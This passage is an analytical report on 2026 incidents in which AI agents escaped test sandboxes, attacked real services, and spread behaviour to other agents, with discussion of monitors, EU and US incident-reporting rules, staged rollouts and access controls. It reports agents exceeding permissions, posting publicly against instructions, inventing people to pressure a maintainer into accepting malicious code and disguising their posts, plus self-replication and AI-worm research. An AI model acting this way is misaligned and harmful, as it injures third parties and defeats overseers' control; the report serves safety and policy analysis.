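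OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in real use. The model had been losing track of its instructions during long runs, so OpenAI trained it to remember them. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at the session.

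OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention.

This is a strong case for limited use. OpenAI was monitoring the model, could stop it at any time, and found a fault that might otherwise have first appeared among its customers. It could not have finished all the necessary tests before allowing any use, because it did not yet know it needed some of them.

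However, OpenAI could have learned some of this lesson earlier. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, who was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring whole sequences of actions and thinks such monitoring should be standard.

The "low severity" label also deserves some caution, because a developer that rates failures by their outcome will underrate near misses. One of the actions the safeguards missed was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

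The lesson also did not reach the rest of OpenAI in time. The company published its account on the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the most advanced training runs, which it considered riskiest, rather than on the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI does not say whether the long-running model was among those that attacked Hugging Face, but similar persistence caused trouble in both cases.

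### A post that others had already copied

The July account also includes a small example of a correction that came too late. OpenAI was testing the long-running model internally on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted its method on GitHub.

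OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several contestants had already read it. Six successive record entries cited the method. One was by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude had found the post and used its ideas.

Nobody was hurt, and the contest gained a better training method. But if the post had contained stolen passwords or a pathogen design, the response window would have closed as soon as someone who would misuse them copied it. OpenAI's best chance to respond was in the hour before the post appeared, while the model was still looking for a way out. The monitor that OpenAI later built could in principle have paused the model during that hour. The example therefore supports using such a monitor, but it also shows the limits of correcting an agent after it has acted.

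### The UK institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure just after OpenAI disclosed its own. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an experiment with two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI gave seven models a challenge to solve, across 122 runs in total. It kept the agents away from its internal systems but deliberately gave them internet access. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

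In ten runs, agents took unapproved actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unapproved actions | Unapproved actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The other five models never went beyond their tasks, but this is also weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. Even if they are treated as one group, their results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%, by the rule of three.

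In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

The unapproved activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, a general security tool detected unusual network traffic, and within an hour AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Most of the delay was therefore in detection, which took up to three days. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents while they worked, and is now introducing one.

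Faulty prompts made some agents wrongly believe that they could not solve the challenge by the intended route. That does not fully explain the behaviour, since other agents went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions, or when the agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic started searching its records within two days of the disclosure, but even among specialists, the next failure can happen before the lesson from the last one has spread.

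### Warnings or luck

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In its view, the agents exposed a serious danger and the company is now responding. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. In August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Sam Altman told Axios (2026) that he based his case for caution on rapid progress and "unknown waters" rather than on this one incident.

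Anthropic has "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and more alignment work can overcome the risk. The oldest Anthropic model in the July review continued an attack after identifying the target as real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three isolated incidents cannot establish a trend.

Others give more credit to luck. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky its agents hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, written to persuade people to work on the problem, argues that an attack on a more critical target with weaker security could have done far more damage. It also reports that most of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and that nobody knows why.

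One way to judge this dispute is to ask what limited the harm in each case.

| Incident | What limited the harm |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face cut off the rest |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | PyPI's security software removed it after about an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company | No known response until Anthropic's review in July |
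| Anthropic research model's attack on a company | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Malicious code in AISI's tests | The project's maintainer refused it, and AISI then ended the runs |

Only AISI's staff intervened while their agents were still active. In the other cases, the harm depended on what the target, a third party or the model happened to do. AISI says the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. The record therefore supports Hobbhahn's view of past incidents, but it does not show that later ones must be worse.

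There were also warnings before July. According to 80,000 Hours, independent researchers published evidence in September that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers and ways to escape their sandboxes. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face incident, but described what they did there as "benign tasks". If nobody recognises a warning for months, the developer has little time left to act on it.

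Cotra thinks the margin will narrow. She told Axios that relying on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motives. She wants common, enforced standards for training models that are not driven to cheat. OpenAI has found that some of its training rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which supports her concern about motives. OpenAI is now changing that training too, so the disagreement is about whether such changes will keep up as agents become more capable, and neither side has a measurement that would settle it.

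Some critics reject both descriptions. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute expresses a similar view in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, saying that the systems hacked because people asked them to. Describing AI as "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the hacking possible.

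If Khlaaf is right, the companies could have prevented these failures and did not need to learn from them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* partly supports her argument, since all four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. OpenAI's agents, however, escaped through previously unknown flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested. Blocking them might have required cutting the tests off from the outside world completely, as the security researcher Joshua Saxe suggests. Hobbhahn adds that several developers have seen similar behaviour despite enormous financial incentives to prevent it, so good engineering may contain the behaviour but not eliminate it.

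### Failures that withholding release would not have prevented

All these incidents happened during training, testing or internal use, so a rule that governed only public release would have prevented none of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

The incidents are also weaker evidence about released agents than they seem, because the companies had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during these exercises and found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. But customers may run agents far more often than testers do. If a released agent is a hundredth as likely to fail on each run but runs a thousand times as often, the expected number of failures rises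 tenfold. Ordinary safeguards also failed to protect PocketOS's database from a released agent.

Withholding a model can also do harm. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman argues that when companies restrict access to models with hacking skills, defenders lose time they could have spent finding and fixing flaws. When the interviewer asked why OpenAI had not used its own models to check its sandbox earlier, Brockman replied that a sandbox had been in place and that models a few months older would have made much less progress. His argument for access is sound but incomplete, because OpenAI had the best access of anyone and still did not find the holes before its agents did.

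Limited, monitored use of an agent is easiest to defend when the agent's permissions prevent it from causing serious harm before anyone can intervene. If an agent can only propose changes to a copy of a database, its developer can let it make mistakes and learn from them. An agent with internet access and instructions to hack needs much stronger containment, even if its developer never sells it.

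### Failures that spread by themselves

A self-propagating failure spreads from system to system without further human action. Stopping the agent that started it may achieve little, because the correction has to reach every affected system while their number is still growing. Such a failure can violate the conditions on time, early cases and correction at once.

#### Spread between agents

Behavior has already spread among agents. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 50 OpenAI agents joined the July message board within its first three hours. If the board began with one agent, the number doubled about every 32 minutes, so it would have almost quadrupled during an hour's delay in responding. But OpenAI was running all of these agents, so it could end the spread by stopping them. The German wiki was a harder case because OpenAI did not own the site.

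Claude's use of the speedrun post shows that one company's agent can use what another company's agent left in public. That material was harmless, and nobody in these accounts saw harmful instructions spread this way between unrelated companies' agents, so such spread remains conjecture.

Researchers have built an AI worm in the laboratory. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built AI email assistants and showed that a malicious message could make one assistant leak personal data or send spam, then pass the message on to others. The message could spread without anyone clicking on anything. The experiment showed that the worm can work, but did not measure how fast it would spread among real products with current defences. A provider can block the message at once for every assistant that uses a model it runs, but not for assistants that use other companies' models or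 run locally.

#### Models that copy themselves

A model could also copy its own weights to another machine and start running there. Its developer would then lose control of the copy, as developers do when they publish a model's weights. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, breaks this ability into 86 tasks in 20 groups, such as obtaining computing power and copying weights. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the groups with ten attempts at each task. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

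That conclusion is old for this field. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success on such tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023, and in 2026 agents broke into real servers and stole credentials. Agents therefore have several of the skills they would need to spread themselves. But Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out during its three incidents, and OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face attack mentions stolen credentials and data but no copied weights. A model that escapes, pays for its own computers and keeps multiplying is still conjecture. It would probably spread far more slowly than Slammer, since each copy of a large model needs expensive hardware.

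#### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, needed no such hardware. It was ordinary malware rather than an AI agent, though Unit 42, a security research team, judged with moderate confidence that its author had used a language model to write part of it. The security company ReversingLabs dated the first infected package to 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. Programmers raised the alarm the next day, and by 16 September researchers had counted more than 180 infected packages.

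If the worm began with one package and those counts are roughly right, it doubled about every six hours. To keep the total below 100, a response would have had to take effect within about 40 hours. This estimate is rough because researchers were still finding old infections as well as new ones. On 23 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the total at over 500, so it had doubled fewer than two more times in a week. By then GitHub, which owns npm, had removed the infected packages it knew of and was blocking uploads that carried signs of the worm.

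A new version of the worm appeared in late November. GitHub had identified the problem after the first outbreak and announced stricter rules for npm's access keys, but ten weeks later it was still introducing them. The security firm Wiz soon counted more than 25,000 affected code repositories on GitHub, with about 1,000 more appearing every half hour at one stage. GitHub could block the worm centrally because every infected package had to pass through npm. An AI developer can block agents centrally only if they run on its own machines.

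## What incident reports can catch

A developer can stop agents that run on its own machines, but it cannot search another company's records. If it reports a failure, other companies can look for the same one in their own systems, and authorities can act where the developer cannot or will not.

### Deadlines in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act has one set of reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In the United States, three states have passed their own laws for developers of advanced models.

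| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts when | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved | Yes, for companies that signed it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for such disruption or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, learns of the incident | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
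| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits) | An independent audit every year | The audit falls due, whether or not anyone has found an incident | No; from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

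The first row comes from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

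The periods for high-risk systems appear in the amended law on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the earlier of the two starting dates applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and the later one to AI inside regulated products. The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due in August 2026, and those for AI inside products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The dates for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

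All the reporting deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, not from when it happens. The code's deadline can start even later, because a company may know about an incident before it knows that its own model was involved. Only the Illinois audit does not depend on the company's discovery, so an auditor might find an incident that the company has missed, though perhaps a year late.

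### What the deadlines can do

If the earliest of Anthropic's evaluation incidents happened on 15 April 2026, Anthropic found it 100 days later, on 24 July. With a deadline of 15 days after discovery, the authorities would have heard about it within 115 days of the event. A 72-hour deadline is a fifth as long, but it would have reduced the total only to 103 days, about a tenth less.

A deadline that ran from the event would do more, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so in practice the rule would have to require companies to look for incidents. If Anthropic had had to check every test run within a week, it could have found even an incident on 30 April by 7 May, eleven weeks sooner than it did, provided the check recognised the signs.

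For fast harms, the deadlines are longer than the whole response window. Claude's malicious package was online for about an hour. OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours, so even a 72-hour deadline counted from the first theft would have fallen about 14 hours after their last action. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it, which was prompt by any of these standards, but the break-in had already been over for eight days.

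Deadlines matter more when a company notices a warning sign before serious harm occurs. For example, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after a security alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. If a rule had required OpenAI to report that alert the same day and given an authority seven days to respond, the response would have been due about a week before the break-in.

| Reporting deadline | Report due | Authority acts by | Compared with the break-in of 11–13 July |
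|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 29 June | 6 July | 5 days before it began |
| 72 hours | 30 June | 7 July | 4 days before it began |
| 5 days | 2 July | 9 July | 2 days before it began |
| 15 days | 12 July | 19 July | 6 days after it ended |

The authority would also have had to see a danger that OpenAI's own staff had missed, which is far from certain. The EU has no such rule. The code's deadlines apply only once a model has contributed to serious harm. If a near miss undermines a company's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the company has to update its risk report, but only "within a reasonable amount of time".

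### How one disclosure led to others

In July 2026 a public disclosure worked much faster than any of these deadlines. Anthropic began to search its records within two days of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and a day later it had found all three of its incidents. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would have caught them. His complaint is a serious criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but it is also the best evidence for disclosure, because OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic a reason to look.

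On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, an outside company whose tests it had used, about the incidents. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed the following week. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real website, so a model broke into the real one. Anthropic had had a very similar incident. OpenAI's own review of the Hugging Face break-in also found that its models had got into a few accounts on other services during separate tests (OpenAI, 2026).

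Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts. According to The Next Web, the company now requires outside partners to meet conditions before testing unreleased models without safeguards.

Anthropic was able to find the failure in its own tests because OpenAI had described it in enough detail for others to know what to search for, and because Anthropic had run similar tests and kept the transcripts. The two companies also shared a supplier, so one faulty setup had affected both. A notice that an unnamed company had suffered a serious cybersecurity breach would have been much less useful.

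Others may still respond too late. The UK AISI's agents went beyond their task days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI stopped them but did not tell OpenAI until six days later, on 3 August.

Voluntary disclosures also leave things out. Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment, and whether it had told any government. By his account, Anthropic's reply did not answer his questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

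### What goes unreported

Public incident databases can record only incidents that become public. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* is an entry in a database that gathers press articles. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and classified the event. Journalists could not have written about Anthropic's incidents before the company published them on 30 July, so the database could not include them for about three months. Counts from such databases also rise and fall with press interest, as they did for chatbots and self-harm.

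Reports under the code should be much better evidence. They have to include when the incident started and ended, the chain of events that led to it, and what the company did in response. Researchers could use the dates to work out the response times that AI providers' threat reports usually omit. But companies send the reports to the AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities, not to one another, so a developer whose model has the same fault will learn nothing from them unless the AI Office passes on the lessons.

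#### Unclear definitions

A company also has to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) describes this threshold as hard to apply uniformly, particularly for high-risk systems. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft, on 26 September, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the draft as favouring a broad scope. California's definition is narrower in that it counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, although it separately counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that broke into a company's systems without hurting anyone might therefore not qualify.

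Incident reports can miss slow harms. The code's 15-day category includes serious harm to mental health, but if a user in distress comes to harm, the provider may not know that its chatbot contributed. In that case, the 15-day period never starts. Drug-safety reporting has the same weakness with common illnesses.

#### Fear of liability

A company may also keep quiet about an incident to protect itself. The Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether that will hold in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents publicly, and both may now face formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

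Suppose a company cares only about fines and expects outsiders to discover one hidden incident in ten. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine for a hidden incident is more than ten times the fine for a reported one. If the maximum fine is 3% of sales, the fine for a reported incident would have to stay below 0.3%. Full immunity would go too far, because a careless company could escape any penalty by reporting. Regulators can also encourage reporting by increasing the chance of discovery, for instance through audits or whistleblower protection.

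### Whether EU law covers tests

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may fall outside the AI Act. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Lawyers quoted in the press have argued that this exclusion puts the tests out of the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

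There is a reasonable case that the rules do cover these incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code also commits signatories to track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would naturally include testing. And the exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took part in the same attack. However, the code only explains how to comply with the Act, so it cannot cover models that the Act excludes.

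If the exemption does cover such tests, a company could have to report a break-in by a model it has released, but not the same break-in a day before release, even though the harm to the victim would be the same. California's law avoids part of this problem because, according to METR, it applies to a developer from the moment it begins training a large enough model.

### Who can order a halt

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding. The article sets no time limit for any of these steps.

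The inquiry into the July incidents is one indication of how quickly the Commission works. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and had sent its first requests for information by 9 October. In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that a decision to open formal proceedings could be delayed until January. The Commission might move faster in an urgent case, but it has not yet shown that it can.

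Taking a model off the market would also not have affected OpenAI's prototype, which was never on the market. The Commission can request other safeguards, but only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules for those evaluations.

For high-risk systems, national authorities will have to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If the company takes its full 15 days to report, those measures could come as late as 22 days after discovery, or nine days where the two-day deadline applies. This would be quick enough for many harms that accumulate slowly, such as wrongful rejections by a hiring tool. It would be far too slow to help the first victims of an agent that deletes databases, though it could protect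 later ones.

The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the government would decide before the response window for public use opens. The Act would not by itself stop a harmful internal test.

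The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's security alerts could have questioned the 27 June decision the same day, without waiting for a report. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law.

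## Widening the window with staged rollouts, selected testers and usage caps

A developer can give itself more time to respond to faults, without waiting for a regulator, by limiting who uses a new model, how much they use it and what it may do. Each limit works in a different way to reduce the damage a fault causes before anyone responds.

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
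|---|---|---|
| Release to a small percentage of users | The size of the harm at onset and the number of uses per day | The share of harmful events that people report |
| Preview for selected testers | The reporting probability, if the developer watches them closely | What people outside the group will do, including attackers |
| Identity checks | The chance of harm per use, by keeping out some hostile users, and attribution time | Harm by verified users, or by thieves using their accounts |
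| Cap on use | How fast one account can do harm | The total from many accounts |
| Cap on an agent's spending or permissions | The most harm one failure can do, or how fast that harm grows | How often the agent fails |
| Automatic pause | Decision time | Detection time |
| Rehearsed rollback | Remediation time | Harm that has already happened |

### What a small rollout can find

Suppose a product has 100 million uses a day, and a new version harms someone once in a million uses. The developer first releases the version to 1% of users for two weeks. They use it a million times a day, or 14 million times in all, and about 14 of those uses harm someone. If people report one harm in 100, the developer can expect 0.14 reports. There is an 87% chance that it receives none and concludes that the version is safe.

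We can then expect the full release to cause the same 900 events as without the trial, if the team again waits for five reports and takes four days to correct the fault.

Now suppose the developer catches half of the harmful events in the trial, for instance by having software check every conversation. The fifth report comes after about ten events, or ten days, and the correction takes four more days. The expected total falls from 914 events to 14.

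| Two-week trial | Expected harmful events | Reporting probability | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users | 14 | 1% | 13% |
| 10% of users | 140 | 1% | 75% |
| 1% of users, watched closely | 14 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 testers, 20 uses each per day, every event noticed | 0.28 | 100% | 24% |

For a 95% chance of at least one report, the expected number of reports must be about three. With 14 events, each would need a 21% chance of being reported. If that chance stayed at 1%, the trial would have to last 300 days.

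The 1,000 testers will probably miss the harm however closely the developer watches them, because they don't use the product enough. They have a much better chance of seeing it if they try to provoke it. If that makes the failure 100 times as likely, they can expect to see it 28 times.

Some faults depend on an event that may not happen during the trial. The garbled supplier file that makes every agent delete a database arrives about once in 1,000 days. A two-week trial with ten agents instead of 1,000 would limit the damage to ten databases if the file arrived, but it would have only a 1.4% chance of revealing the fault.

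For a harm that spreads, starting with a hundredth as many affected systems adds 6.6 doublings to the response window. This gives the developer about 40 more hours if the harm doubles every six hours, as the Shai-Hulud worm roughly did, but only 56 more seconds if it spreads as fast as the Slammer worm.

### Mythos Preview and its selected testers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in credits so they could look for flaws before attackers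 had a similar model.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, but repairs were much slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, estimates that the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software. The maintainers had patched 75 of them. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design the patches.

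The count was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches. But companies using a publicly available Claude model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the slower disclosure process for open-source projects and their reliance on volunteers.

Anthropic learned a good deal from this trial about how long defenders take to respond. The trial was less useful for predicting misuse, because Anthropic had chosen organisations that it trusted and that wanted to fix flaws. The company had to ask other people to try to get past its safeguards to find out how attackers might do it.

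#### The split between Fable and Mythos

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, including providers of power, water and healthcare. A week later, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while existing users of Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards.

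Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, which helps it notice attacks spread over many requests.

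Before the release, participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden abilities. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

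### Checking who the user is

OpenAI also restricts its most permissive cyber models, but it puts more weight on identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests.

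OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access available in May. Ordinary GPT‑5.5 refuses to turn a published flaw into a working exploit, but it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server if the user is a verified defender. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, will also prepare an attack on a live target. Early testers used it to probe critical systems and confirm serious flaws. OpenAI expects to widen access as its checks improve. Neither announcement includes figures on how often verified users have misused their access, so outsiders cannot judge how well the checks work.

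Identity checks can keep out some attackers and show investigators whose account to examine. They don't help if a thief uses a verified account, so from 1 June OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI also warns that it may limit access when it cannot see how people are using a model, for example because a customer has arranged for it to keep no data.

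Anthropic moved to a similar system in October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's general models block most cyber work, while security teams can apply for one of three tiers with fewer restrictions. Project Glasswing's members moved to the "Specialized Access" tier. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, says participants must let Anthropic retain data, and those in the basic "Defense Access" tier must stop using access keys by 15 December 2026. That closes one route for attackers like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who used a stolen AI key for about three weeks.

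### Capping use, spending and permissions

A cap on use limits what one account can do, but an attacker can divide the work among many accounts. If each account could make 1,000 requests a day, the operator in Bangladesh with 29 Claude accounts could make 29,000, and the network of nearly 5,000 accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba could make almost five million. The provider can cap the accounts' combined use only after it recognises that they are linked.

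A spending cap has a similar weakness. If each agent may spend $200 a day, a fault in one agent can cost its owner no more than that, but a fault shared by 1,000 agents can cost $200,000 a day. The developer also needs a cap on the total. Both caps must stop the spending when they are reached, unlike the limit at Knight Capital, which did not stop the firm's software.

Limits on permissions can turn a sudden harm into a gradual one. Suppose an agent can delete all 60,000 of a shop's order records with one command. If the database lets it delete only ten records a minute, deleting them all would take 100 hours, and the shop would lose 1% of them in the first hour. An alarm set for 100 deletions would go off within ten minutes. The database must enforce this limit itself, because an agent may look for a way round a limit that it controls.

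A provider can also give people a model's results without letting them instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that has let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 since August 2026. The scan returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers cannot use it to request an exploit, and a person must approve each patch. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who submitted someone else's code, so the provider also has to check whose code it is scanning.

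### Pausing and rolling back

An automatic pause saves the time people would spend deciding whether to stop. With the one-in-a-million fault, a correction within an hour of the alarm would prevent nearly all of the 400 events that follow it, but none of the 500 that come before. To prevent some of those 500, the developer needs an earlier sign to trigger the pause, such as an unusual number of deletion commands.

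A rollback takes longer if staff have never done one. They can rehearse by moving a small share of users back to the earlier version, timing the change and checking that customers' products still work. A full rehearsal also includes finding every running copy of the model. OpenAI missed one version of the model family that attacked Hugging Face and needed another six days to find it.

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Fable and Mythos without warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a government order barring all foreign nationals from using either model arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the release. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, though customers could still use its older models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic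 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed the shutdown the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

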